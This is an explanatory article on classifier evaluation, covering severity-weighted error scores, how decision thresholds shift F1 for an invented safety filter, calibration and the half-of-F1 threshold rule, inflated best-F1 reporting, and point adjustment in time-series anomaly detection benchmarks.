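
F1 counts every miss equally, so correcting filter A's 60 harassment misses raises it as much as correcting its 60 self-harm misses. A company that considers some misses worse than others can give the worse ones more weight.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard system in translation research, annotators mark each error and record its category and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave 25 points to a passage too garbled to analyse, 5 to a major error, 1 to a minor error and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the translation systems while keeping their ranking stable. The weight therefore doesn't measure how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one.

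The weights can change the ranking considerably. Of ten sets of translations from Chinese to English, one by a human translator was the worst for minor errors but came second overall, because it had few major ones.

Weighted scores are comparable only if they use the same weights, and papers differ in the weights they use. Almaghout and colleagues still used the weights 5, 1 and 0.1 in 2026. Magdy and colleagues add a "critical" level worth 25 points. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) leaves that level out because it found no meaningful difference between critical and major errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) adds up severities from 1 to 4, so its worst error counts only four times as much as its mildest.

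Suppose the company counts a missed self-harm or weapons message as heavily as five missed harassment or fraud messages. A's misses then total 560 points and B's total 320. B is the better choice at any weight above 1.

The third filter from the earlier comparison, which misses 150 harassment, 25 fraud, 5 self-harm and 20 weapons messages, scores closer to B. With the same weights, it scores 300 points and B scores 320, where lower is better. If a missed self-harm message counts only double and a missed weapons message still counts five times, B is better, with 260 points to the third filter's 285. To choose between the two filters, the company has to decide how serious a missed self-harm message is compared with a missed weapons message.

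It is therefore worth trying several weights before trusting a ranking. Ding counted one major error as five minor ones, after asking ten interpreters what the ratio should be. On part of the prepared speech, one system beat 17 of the 26 people with a weight of 3, 16 with a weight of 5, 11 with a weight of 10, and 10 when only major errors counted. On the interview, the weight made much less difference to the system that was strongest on the speech, which beat between 3 and 6 people whatever the weight.

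Similar weighted totals can still come from different kinds of error. On the same part of the speech, that strongest system scored 7.0, close to the average of 6.0 for the eight best people. But it made four major errors of meaning, compared with their average of 1.2, and no minor omissions, compared with their average of 5.9.

Severity is also harder to label consistently than category. Magdy and colleagues had two annotators label 377 items, and kappa was 0.681 for the broad category of an error but 0.427 for its severity. Their score subtracts the error points per word from 1 and multiplies the result by 100, with a minimum of 0. In a ten-word sentence, one major error gives a score of 50 and one critical error gives 0, so a single disagreement about severity can change the score by 50 points.

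A count of errors and a weighted score can rank models differently. On the Saudi-dialect benchmark, GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors (103) but had an average score of 52.6%, just behind Kimi K3, which made 114 errors and scored 53.1%. Experts gave points for each element of a correct answer and took points away for errors the model introduced, so a bad answer could score below zero. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues attribute GPT-5.6's second place partly to a few severe failures.

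A difference of half a point over 31 questions is much too small to rank the two models, because GPT-5.6's results varied so widely that the margin of error on its average is about 12 points either way. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues write that the ranking stays the same when questions worth more points count for more, but by their own figures GPT-5.6 then leads 54.3% to 52.9%. The ranking also depends on one question, a request for information about a traditional kind of men's footwear, on which GPT-5.6 scored −45% and Kimi K3 scored 62%. Without that question, GPT-5.6 would lead by about three points.

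## How the decision threshold changes F1, overall and by category

All the results for filter A so far come from a threshold of 0.5. The company can lower the threshold to catch more harmful messages, or raise it to block fewer harmless ones, without retraining the filter.

| Threshold | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 900 | 500 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 5.6% | 0.750 |
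| 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.2% | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 600 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.6% | 0.727 |

Of these three thresholds, 0.5 gives the highest F1, though one in between, such as 0.45, might do slightly better. At an F1 of 0.80, one more true positive offsets 1.5 more false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds three false positives for every true positive gained, so F1 falls. Raising it to 0.8 loses 200 true positives and removes only 150 false positives, but it would have to remove 300 to keep F1 at 0.80.

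As the threshold falls, recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, but Christen and colleagues point out that it can rise if the newly flagged cases are mostly positive. F1 is 0 if no message reaches the threshold, and 0.18 on this test set if every message does, because the filter then catches all 1,000 harmful messages.

Recall changes by very different amounts for the four kinds of harm:

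| Kind of harmful message | Recall at 0.3 | Recall at 0.5 | Recall at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (600) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Fraud (250) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Encouraging self-harm (100) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Weapons instructions (50) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers F1 but raises recall for self-harm messages from 0.40 to 0.60. A team that chose the threshold by F1 alone would reject this change. The F1 scores at 0.3 and 0.8 differ by only 0.023, but the filter catches 60 self-harm messages at 0.3 and 14 at 0.8.

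Suppose again that a missed self-harm or weapons message counts as much as five missed harassment or fraud messages. Lowering A's threshold to 0.3 then cuts the weighted total of misses from 560 to 340 but blocks 300 more harmless messages. That is worth it if blocking a harmless message is less than about 0.73 times as bad as missing a harassment message. Lowering the threshold is still a poor substitute for using a better filter. Filter B catches 80 self-harm messages and 40 weapons messages with 200 false positives, while A at 0.3 catches 60 and 30 with 500.

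### A filter that looks worse at 0.5

Now suppose the company also tests another filter, C, on the same messages:

| Filter and threshold | TP | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 0.800 |
| C at 0.5 | 600 | 50 | 0.727 |
| C at 0.2 | 850 | 180 | 0.837 |

Filter C at a threshold of 0.2 catches 50 more harmful messages than filter A at the default of 0.5, and blocks 20 fewer harmless ones. The company chose 0.2 by trying thresholds on the test messages themselves, which makes C look slightly better than it is. A looks clearly better when both filters use 0.5 because that compares a strict setting of C with a moderate setting of A. C at 0.5 has exactly the same counts as A at 0.8.

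Neither filter's scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.5 need not mean the same thing for both. If they were calibrated, 30% of messages scored 0.3 would be harmful, and so on. C gives scores between 0.2 and 0.5 to 380 messages, of which 250 (66%) are harmful. Calibrated scores would put that share between 20% and 50%, so C's scores are too low in this range. A's scores are too high between 0.3 and 0.5, where only 100 of 400 messages (25%) are harmful.

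Real filters differ in the same way. *FanarGuard* (2025) presents a safety filter for Arabic language models and compares it with two versions of Google's filter ShieldGemma. The researchers tried a range of thresholds for ShieldGemma and found the best were 0.14 for the smaller version and 0.17 for the larger. They then kept each model's threshold the same across all the benchmarks.

A very low F1 can also come from the threshold. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a model called Laya had a precision of 72.3% but a recall of 6.1% on a hate-speech dataset, which gives an F1 of about 0.11. This score could come from a model that can't recognise hate speech or from a good model whose threshold is far too strict.

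The default threshold can also hide an improvement. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained neural networks to find 19 human values, such as security and achievement, in sentences from news articles and party manifestos. At a threshold of 0.5, a single network had a macro F1 of 0.282 and a combination of three had 0.284. After the researchers tuned one threshold for each system on separate data, the scores were 0.317 and 0.335, so the gain from combining networks rose from 0.002 to 0.018.

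### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

For calibrated scores, there is a simple rule. Lipton and colleagues proved that the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1.

A short version of the argument starts by sorting the messages from the highest score to the lowest and flagging them one at a time. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged messages plus the number of harmful ones, so each new flag adds 1 to it. The numerator, 2TP, rises by 2 if the new message is harmful and by nothing otherwise. With calibrated scores, a message with score s is harmful with probability s, so the numerator rises by 2s on average. On a large test set, the new score is then about

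(2TP + 2s) / (2TP + FP + FN + 1)

Flagging another item raises F1 only if the item's score is greater than half the current F1. The first flag always helps, because F1 starts at 0. Further down the list the scores fall, and at some point they drop below half the F1 reached so far. Every flag after that lowers F1, so F1 is highest where the score equals half of F1.

For calibrated scores, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. It is 0.40 for a filter with a maximum F1 of 0.80, and 0.25 for one with a maximum of 0.50. A worse filter therefore has to flag messages on weaker evidence to reach its best F1. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with the usual approach in decision theory, where the threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is. If the company bought a weaker filter and tuned it for F1, the filter would block messages on weaker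 evidence, even though blocking a harmless message would be just as bad as before.

Their general theorem doesn't need calibrated scores. The filter should flag messages that share a score if the odds that they are harmful are at least TP/(TP+FP+FN), calculated at the best threshold. For an F1 of 0.80, that ratio is 0.67, or two harmful messages for every three harmless ones, which is again 40% harmful. Flagging C's messages between 0.2 and 0.5 as a group raises F1 because 66% of them are harmful, while flagging A's messages between 0.3 and 0.5 lowers it because only 25% are.

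Yeste and Rosso compared the rule with their own results. Under the rule, the best threshold would be about 0.17, half of their macro F1 of 0.335, but the best thresholds they found were between 0.23 and 0.29. The difference was due to poor calibration. Only 18% to 20% of the sentences with scores in that range expressed the value in question, which is close to the rule's 17%. This is a rough check, because the rule applies to the F1 of a single label and macro F1 is an average over 19 labels.

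### When the scores carry no information

The rule has an odd consequence for a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a filter gives every message a score of 0.1, which is the share of harmful messages in the test set. These scores are calibrated, but they don't separate one message from another. If the filter flags c messages at random, about 0.1c of them are harmful, and its F1 is about

0.2c / (1,000 + c)

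This F1 rises with c, so the filter gets its best F1 by flagging everything. At prevalence b, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.18 for the invented test set and 0.67 for one that is half positive. The half-of-F1 rule gives the same result for the invented test set, because it puts the threshold at 0.09, half of 0.18, and every message scores 0.1.

This also means that the best decision about one message depends on the others in the batch. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is the most suspicious message in the batch, flagging it raises the expected F1, because flagging nothing gives 0. But if the batch also contains thousands of messages that each have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 0.67, so the best threshold is about 0.33 and the same message should not be flagged. A company can avoid this dependence by fixing its threshold in advance,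 but a threshold tuned on one mix of messages may not suit another.

Lipton and colleagues saw what this can do in practice when they built a program to tag biomedical articles with Medical Subject Headings, a vocabulary of 26,853 labels. The program worked from titles and abstracts. To speed up training, they compressed the data on which words appeared, and this can erase the signal from very rare words. They then gave each label the threshold that would maximise macro F1. Some of the labels that the program assigned most often were surprising:

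| Label | Times assigned | Maximum F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Male | 1,472 | 0.806 | 0.403 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |

The program assigned the label "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. Its scores for that label were practically useless, so assigning the label very freely maximised its F1. That F1 was only 0.0005, too low for anyone to use the classifier for that label alone, but easy to overlook in an average over thousands of labels.

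Tuning the thresholds for micro F1 produced no obvious errors, because hundreds of articles wrongly labeled as being about platypuses would have lowered the pooled score. For a rare label whose scores are useless, micro F1 is highest when the program never assigns the label. This avoids the false positives, but the program still can't find the articles that are about platypuses.

### Image detectors at the default threshold

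*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that try to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Its main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random positive case (here a generated image) gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and doesn't depend on a threshold. The paper also reports recall, false positive rates and F1 at the default threshold of 0.5.

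On the hardest set of images, the detector LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 but a recall of only 12%, because it scored nearly all images, real and generated, below the 0.5 threshold. It flagged fewer than 0.05% of the real ones. DMID had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but came fifth on F1 with 0.63. EFFORT came second on F1 with 0.68, but it wrongly flagged 59% of the real images as generated.

The F1 scores in this comparison give real and generated images equal weight, as if half of the test set were generated:

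F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + false positive rate)

A detector that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.67, almost as high as EFFORT's. LASTED's recall of 12% corresponds to an F1 of about 0.21. Lowering its threshold to 0 would more than triple that F1, but LASTED would then be useless because it would flag everything.

Across all the detectors, the rankings by F1 and by AUROC had a correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that readers should look at F1 together with the false positive rate. AUROC is the better guide to how well a detector's scores separate generated images from real ones, but anyone who runs LASTED with its default settings will still miss 88% of the generated images.

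Some detectors output only a yes or a no, so their AUROC is the average of recall and the share of real images they pass. It too describes a single operating point. Safety filters that write their verdict in words also have a single operating point unless evaluators recover a score from them. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for local language and culture, uses the probability of the verdict's first token as a score to calculate AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

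### One threshold or one for each category

One threshold can be strict for some kinds of input and lenient for others. Gushchin and colleagues sorted images into five groups based on a program's attractiveness scores. AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.77 in every group, but the detectors gave attractive images higher scores, whether the images were real or generated. As a result, at a threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged 8.8% of the real images in the least attractive group and 16.0% in the most attractive. They missed 58.4% of the generated images in the least attractive group and 45.0% in the most attractive.

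The classifier of human values had a similar problem. It found 55% of the sentences that expressed one value, concern for the welfare of others, in manifestos and 41% of those in news. It also wrongly applied that label to 8.1% of the other sentences in manifestos and 2.8% of those in news.

A separate threshold for each group could correct such shifts if the group is known before the decision. A program can rate how attractive an image is, and a document's source shows whether it is a manifesto. The kind of harm in a message is harder to know in advance, because the filter is meant to help detect it. Filter A gives one score for harm in general, so the company would need a second program to predict the topic first.

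Suppose it adds a program that guesses each message's topic, and uses a threshold of 0.3 for messages that seem to be about self-harm or weapons and 0.5 for everything else. If the program guesses the topic of every harmful message correctly, the filter catches 830 of them: 540 harassment, 200 fraud, 60 self-harm and 30 weapons. F1 rises above 0.80 only if there are fewer than 245 false positives. The 0.5 threshold already produces 200, so fewer than 45 of the 300 harmless messages with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 can seem to be about self-harm or weapons. That may be hard to achieve, since messages from people describing their own distress already cause many of A's false positives.

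Setting a separate threshold for each category is easier when a filter gives each category its own score. Ovalle and colleagues' filter produces 14 such scores, but they applied the same threshold to all of them. A company worried about chemical weapons could catch more requests about them by lowering the threshold for that category alone. But Ovalle and colleagues' limit of flagging 5% of safe requests covers all 14 categories together, so if the lower threshold flagged more safe requests, the company would have to raise the threshold for another category.

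Separate thresholds also don't always improve F1. Yeste and Rosso compared four ways to set the thresholds for their 19 values, using separate data to choose them:

| Threshold | Macro F1 | Values found, compared with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every value | 0.284 | 39% too few |
| One tuned threshold for every value | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| A threshold for each value, tuned for its F1 | 0.338 | 30% too many |
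| A threshold for each value, set to match how often experts used it | 0.336 | 1% too many |

Tuning a single threshold raised macro F1 considerably, but tuning 19 separate thresholds produced no measurable further gain. The last three rows are practically tied on F1, but only the last gives accurate totals. Thresholds tuned for F1 are so low that the model labels many sentences with a value that is probably absent. Tuning for F1 is therefore a poor way to estimate how often politicians appeal to security.

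No choice of thresholds can separate cases whose scores overlap. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tests whether the self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service can sort messages into four levels of suicide risk, from "indicator" to "attempt". The researchers set the boundaries at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 after looking at the score distribution. The scores for suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour still overlapped, and they concluded that no fixed threshold cleanly separates neighbouring levels.

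### Category labels and category F1

A filter's operating point can also change while every threshold stays the same. *GLiGuard* presents a filter that gives each request a general label, safe or unsafe, and can also assign it to categories of harm. The category thresholds are fixed at 0.5. Its developers compared two rules: flag a request only if the general label is "unsafe", or flag it if the filter assigns a category of harm as well. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

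| Benchmark | General label only | General label or any category of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| Mean | 87.0 | 87.7 |

The second rule can only add flags, so it works like a lower threshold. It raises F1 on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where a large share of the requests are clearly harmful, and lowers it on OpenAI Moderation, where it causes more false alarms on borderline requests. The developers chose the second rule for its higher mean F1, but the first rule would have had the higher mean if the table had included one more benchmark like OpenAI Moderation. They also chose the rule using the same benchmarks on which they reported their results.

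When an evaluation gives an F1 for each category, the scores depend on which cases it includes. If the company calculated filter A's F1 on the 1,000 harmful messages alone, there could be no false positives. F1 would rise from 0.75 at a threshold of 0.8 to 0.89 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.3, and it would reach 1 if the filter blocked everything.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, calculate category F1 only on unsafe conversations. They do this to measure how well a filter names the kind of harm, separately from whether it notices harm at all. A wrong category on an unsafe conversation still counts as a false positive, but any category on a safe one is free. Their benchmark has 15 categories, and a conversation can belong to several. These are some of their results, in percent:

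| Filter | Accuracy, safe or unsafe | F1 for "unsafe" | Macro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, as released | 76.1 | 80.2 | 26.6 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, as released | 63.7 | 75.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, trained on the benchmark | 89.0 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2 | 91.5 | 71.0 |

Of the two filters tested as released, ShieldGemma has a much higher category F1. But its accuracy and its F1 for "unsafe" imply that the safe conversations it correctly passed made up only about 7.5% of the test set. At least 36% of the conversations in the pool were safe, so if the test set had a similar mix, ShieldGemma flagged nearly four fifths of the safe ones or more. These false alarms don't affect its category F1. Its F1 of 75.6% for "unsafe" is also about what a filter would get by flagging everything.

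The released filters have low category scores partly because the category names are unfamiliar. Even after training, category F1 is about 20 points below the F1 for "unsafe", so these filters are much better at detecting harmful messages than at identifying the type of harm. This matters little if the company blocks every harmful message in the same way, but a lot if it sends self-harm messages to a crisis team and fraud to the police.

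Mo, Wen and colleagues built RouteGuard, which uses separate filters instead of separate thresholds. A first model selects which of five specialised filters should examine a conversation, and each filter can label only the harms in its own area. The researchers compared the specialised filters with a single filter of the same size, using macro F1 within each area. For harm by AI agents, the specialised filter scored 93.6% and the single filter 83.1%. For social risks, such as hate speech and misinformation, the single filter scored higher, with 74.2% against 71.8%.

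## Choosing a threshold without inflating the result

The company picked filter C's threshold on the test messages themselves. A sounder procedure chooses the threshold on one set of messages and tests it on another:

1. Write down what the filter is for and which errors matter most, before looking at any results.
2. Choose the threshold on validation data, a labelled set that played no part in training and contains none of the test messages.
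3. Freeze the threshold, along with every other setting of the filter.
4. Run the filter on the test set once and report the result.

If the company changes the threshold because it dislikes the test result, it has used the test set as validation data and needs new messages for a fair test.

### Four rules for choosing

The purpose of the filter determines which rule to use in step 2. Suppose the validation messages give the same counts for filter A as before, and the company considers only the thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8:

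| Rule | What it requires | Choice for filter A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | Nothing | 0.5 |
| Highest F1 on validation data | Labelled harmful and harmless messages | 0.5 |
| False positive rate of at most 1% | Harmless messages only | 0.8 |
| Lowest total cost, if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm | Labelled messages of both kinds, and agreed costs | 0.3 |

The default threshold's one advantage is that nobody can adjust it to inflate the result. But it can make a good filter score poorly, as it did with C. Tuning the threshold for F1 avoids that problem, but it means accepting F1's trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

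The cost rule weights each type of error by how bad the company considers it. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, filter A's weighted total at a threshold of 0.3 is 5 × 100 + 500 = 1,000, because it misses 100 harmful messages and blocks 500 harmless ones. The totals are 1,200 at 0.5 and 2,050 at 0.8. If the scores are calibrated, the company can calculate the threshold without comparing totals. When a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a message with score s is worthwhile if r × s is greater than 1 − s, so the threshold is 1/(1 + r). This gives about 0.17 for r = 5, though getting people to agree on r is difficult.

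A limit on the false positive rate is easier to agree on, because it can be converted into a number of complaints or hours of review. It also needs no examples of harmful messages. In *ContraLog*, Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026) used such a limit for a program that looks for anomalies in computer logs. They ran the program on normal log sequences and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores, so that it should flag about 5% of normal sequences. Half of each test set was normal, so the false positive rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall. They were 4.9%, 5.6% and 5.2% on the three test sets, close to the intended 5%.

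A stricter limit on the false positive rate requires more harmless validation messages. With 1,000 of them, the threshold for a 1% limit depends on the ten highest scores, and the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Tuning on a small validation set

Tuning for F1 doesn't always beat the default. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, trained a language model to give a probability together with a written explanation, and tested it on three medical tasks. They tuned one threshold per task for F1 on validation data:

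| Task | Validation cases | Test F1 at 0.5 | Test F1 at tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the patient die within 30 days of leaving hospital? | 7,505 | 0.226 | 0.246 |
| Will the patient die within 90 days? | 7,505 | 0.322 | 0.361 |
| Does this study support this claim? | 316 | 0.860 | 0.853 |

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the threshold for the last task did not carry over to the test set because the validation set was small and skewed. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The test set had only 394 cases, and the published precision and recall are consistent with the threshold changing just three decisions, removing two true positives and one false positive.

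There was also less to gain on that task. With calibrated scores, the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1, which is about 0.43 here and close to the default. For the 90-day task it is about 0.18, so the default was much too strict. Tuning the threshold on the 90-day task raised recall from 0.22 to 0.29 and lowered precision from 0.58 to 0.48. A hospital might not consider that an improvement, even though F1 rose.

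### Why best F1 is too high

Best F1, also called oracle F1, is the highest F1 that any threshold gives on the test set. Finding it requires the test labels, which nobody has when the filter is in use.

A small case shows how much luck can add. Suppose a useless filter gives random scores to ten messages, two of them harmful. The company sorts the messages by score, and the harmful ones happen to come second and fifth:

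| Messages flagged, from the top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Flagging five messages gives the best F1, 0.57. But if the company flags the top five of another ten messages, two of which are again harmful, it will catch one of those two on average, for an average F1 of 0.29.

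The example isn't unusually lucky. The two harmful messages can occupy 45 equally likely pairs of places in the ranking, and the best F1 averages 0.50 across them. If the company fixes the number of flags in advance, this filter's average F1 is at most 0.33, which it gets by flagging everything. Searching for the best threshold therefore adds 0.17 to the average F1 of a filter that ranks messages at random.

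Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They show that F1 is especially prone to it. At a strict threshold, F1 depends on a handful of flagged messages, so one message flagged correctly by chance can raise it above the F1 of a better threshold. Accuracy depends on every message at every threshold, so its estimates stabilize quickly as the data grows.

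Lipton and colleagues calculate that, for a useless filter, a single lucky hit can determine which threshold is chosen whenever there are fewer than (1 − b)/b² messages, where b is the prevalence. That limit is 90 messages if 10% are harmful, 9,900 if 1% are, and 999,000 if 0.1% are. Weapons instructions make up 0.5% of the invented test set, so their limit is 39,800. If a company's weapons scores are weak and it tunes a separate weapons threshold on 10,000 messages, it could easily choose one that did well by luck.

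The same luck inflates the F1 on the validation data at the chosen threshold, so the company shouldn't report that figure as the filter's performance either.

The inflation is usually much smaller for a good filter on a large test set, where neighbouring thresholds classify nearly every message the same way. A perfect filter's score can't be inflated, because its F1 is already 1. Reporting the best F1 therefore tends to inflate the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

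### The case for best F1

Researchers who build detectors for anomalies in sensor readings or network traffic often choose to report best F1, partly out of habit. *Time-Series Anomaly Detection with Implicit Neural Representation* (2022), for example, reports best F1 to allow direct comparison with the results of earlier papers, which had used it.

A better argument for giving every detector its own best threshold is that a detector can otherwise win because of its threshold rule. Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, reviewed twelve detectors and found that the detectors' developers had set thresholds in different ways. Some flagged a share of the test cases equal to the known share of anomalies, and others searched for the best threshold. Alvarez and colleagues therefore recommend using each detector's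 best threshold. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Detecting the Undetectable* because they want to compare the quality of the scores, not the threshold rules.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives arguments for and against judging a detector's scores separately from the threshold rule. Any detector can work with any rule, which is a reason to judge the scores separately. But people always use a detector with some rule, and certain rules suit certain detectors. A measure that searches all thresholds may also give weight to ones that nobody would use.

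Best F1 is a reasonable way to compare detectors' scores, but it shouldn't be presented as the performance a buyer can expect. AUPRC also compares scores without a threshold rule, and it doesn't depend on a single lucky threshold. Alvarez and colleagues recommend reporting it as well.

Best F1 can also help diagnose a poor result. *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)* (Smits, 2026) compares it with the F1 a detector achieved at its actual threshold. If the two are close, the threshold is fine. If the achieved F1 is far lower, the threshold is badly set, and if even the best F1 is low, the scores don't separate anomalies from normal cases. By this test, the 95th-percentile rule for computer logs did well. Dietz and colleagues report F1 scores of 83.1%, 96.9% and 97.4% on their three datasets, where the best possible scores were 83.9%, 97.1% and 97.8%.

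Smits's results show how comparing the achieved F1 with the best F1 can mislead. Smits blames the threshold for a low F1 on SMAP, a collection of spacecraft readings. The paper's text and tables give different figures, with the achieved F1 between 0.16 and 0.30 and the best F1 between 0.53 and 0.59. But 38% of the readings are anomalous, so flagging every reading would give an F1 of 0.55. The best F1 is therefore weak evidence that the anomaly scores are good.

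On Daphnet, which contains movement recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the achieved F1 was 0.64 and the best F1 was 0.52. The achieved F1 could not exceed the best F1 if hits were counted the same way for both. According to Smits, only the achieved F1 used point adjustment, a more generous way of counting hits.

### Point adjustment

A sensor may record a machine's temperature every second, and a fault usually affects a long stretch of readings. Under point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, a detector that flags even one reading in the stretch gets credit for detecting all of them. This makes some practical sense, because one alarm is often enough to send an engineer to the machine.

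The trouble is that false alarms still count one by one. Suppose a series has 1,000 readings, 100 of them in a single anomalous stretch, and a detector flags 5% of all readings at random. It will typically flag 5 anomalous readings and 45 normal ones:

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 5 | 45 | 95 | 0.07 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 0.82 |

Random flags have a less than 1% chance of missing the stretch completely. A single flag inside it counts as 100 true positives, while a false alarm counts as only one false positive. Sørbø and Ruocco give a similar example, in which the same output has a plain F1 of 0.17 and a point-adjusted F1 of 0.95.

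Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that this had badly distorted published comparisons. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) describes how they tested random scores against the leading detectors. The random scores had the highest point-adjusted F1 on most of the benchmarks, and the lowest plain F1.

Point adjustment can still make a detector look excellent. Han and colleagues tested Anomaly Transformer, a neural network from 2022, on readings from computer servers. It had a point-adjusted F1 of 0.97 and a plain F1 of 0.05, while an older network, LSTM-VAE, had an adjusted F1 of 0.93 and a plain F1 of 0.54. More than a quarter of the readings were anomalous, so a threshold low enough to flag them all would have given a plain F1 above 0.4, and 0.05 can't be Anomaly Transformer's best. The 0.05 probably comes from a threshold that maximised the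 adjusted score, at which Anomaly Transformer flagged very few readings.

Researchers have proposed several replacements:

| Metric | How it treats an anomalous stretch |
|---|---|
| PA%K | Credits the whole stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it |
| Range-based F1 | Measures how well the flagged stretches overlap the true ones |
| Affiliation F1 | Rewards flags for being close to the stretch in time |
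| VUS-ROC and VUS-PR | Versions of AUROC and AUPRC that allow some leeway at the edges of the stretch |

PA%K is the simplest change. At K = 0 it is the same as point adjustment, and at K = 100 the detector has to flag every reading in the stretch to get the extra credit. The random detector above flags about 5% of the stretch, so it gets no extra credit at K = 20. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) computes F1 at several values of K and takes the area under the curve, rather than relying on a single K. The researchers also chose their threshold on validation data and applied it to the test sets.

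*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that metrics which judge each reading separately resist random guessing without such a repair.

### The best of many runs

Most of the evidence that the replacements work came from the people who proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, independently tested them on six benchmarks. The largest, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series with one anomalous stretch each. For every series and metric, Lyu recorded the best score among six real detectors. Lyu then made up to 41 attempts with useless detectors, whose outputs were random noise, scores that drifted up and down at random, randomly placed spikes or a constant.

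Lyu counted a series as a failure for the metric if the best useless attempt reached 90% of the best real score. A metric was "gameable" if it failed on at least 25% of the series. The failure rates on the UCR archive were:

| Metric | One run | Best of 10 runs | Best of 41 runs | Runs needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
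| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | more than 41 |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% | more than 41 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | more than 41 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | more than 41 |

With a single run, all the replacements for point adjustment stayed well below the 25% line, on this archive and on the other benchmarks. But when only the best of many runs of a detector was reported, affiliation F1 did worse than point adjustment, which failed on about 76% of the series at 41 runs.

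AUROC is easy to inflate because each series has only one anomalous stretch. A score that drifts slowly gives the whole stretch similar ranks, so about one time in ten it puts the stretch in the top tenth of the readings by luck, which makes AUROC at least 0.9. Among ten such scores, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 this way is 65%.

The same luck raises AUPRC only slightly. Only 0.34% of the readings in a typical series are anomalous, so even a stretch in the top tenth can have nearly 30 normal readings ranked above it for every anomalous one, which makes precision about 3%. The best real detectors typically had an AUPRC of about 0.5. A drifting score would come close only if it placed the stretch well within the top 0.5%, which happens less than once in 200 tries.

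Affiliation F1 has a different weakness in that it gives generous credit for near misses. When Lyu shifted the correct answer by four times the length of a typical anomaly, the shifted answer still got almost full marks. A single random score typically got 0.68, while the best real detectors got 1.00, so a few random attempts were often enough to close most of the gap.

There were exceptions. One precision-recall metric, range-AUC-PR, passed the 25% line, but only because the real detectors scored so low on the relevant series that useless ones could match them. On the NAB benchmark, VUS-PR also reached 25% at 41 runs, and range-based F1 reached 35%. On SMD, where the real detectors were strongest, affiliation F1 failed on only 7% of the series. Lyu therefore advises people to check a metric on their own data, prefer metrics based on precision and recall, and state how many runs went into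 a reported score.

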